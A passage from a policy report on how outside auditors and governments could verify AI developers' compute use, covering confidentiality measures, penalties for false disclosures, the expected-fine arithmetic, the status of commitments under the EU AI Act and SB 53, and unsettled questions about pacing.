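Several measures could limit the information that leaves the company. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. An auditor could publish its conclusion, such as whether the reported FLOP is accurate to within 30%, without publishing the evidence. An AI system could read sensitive records and give the auditor only the result, and the developer could then wipe the system's memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a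 meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how third parties could obtain trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a developer's weights or infrastructure.

#### Penalties for false statements

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their disclosures where false statements have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53, and moving as soon as possible to financial reports or a law with stronger penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then order internal checks to be sure they were not signing something false. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to verify how a company divides its compute, though it would still prefer auditors.

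The deterrent depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2026 is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $2 billion. If a company of that size had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be about $200 million, little more than the $160 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at $2 per chip-hour. With a 90% chance, the expected fine would be $1.8 billion. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes, or false records that the company's leaders don't know about.

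### What had developers and lawmakers agreed to by December 2026?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to publish how they divide their compute or to submit their job logs to regular outside audits, although the EU can request some of the records.

Developers' commitments, such as Anthropic's plan for independent monitoring, were voluntary. According to the AI Futures Project, many companies had begun to share information relevant to risk with METR. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, but their signatures did not commit their companies.

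The purpose of such an audit was also unsettled. Leicht (2026) wrote in November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. An auditor needs different evidence to verify a 15% cap on capabilities research than to verify that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

Waiting for an agreement before developing the methods could be a mistake. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments and companies run trials now, choose and vet auditors in advance, and settle what access they would have. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Methods that rely on chip security features, network monitoring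 or power sensors need much more work before they can withstand determined attempts to evade them.
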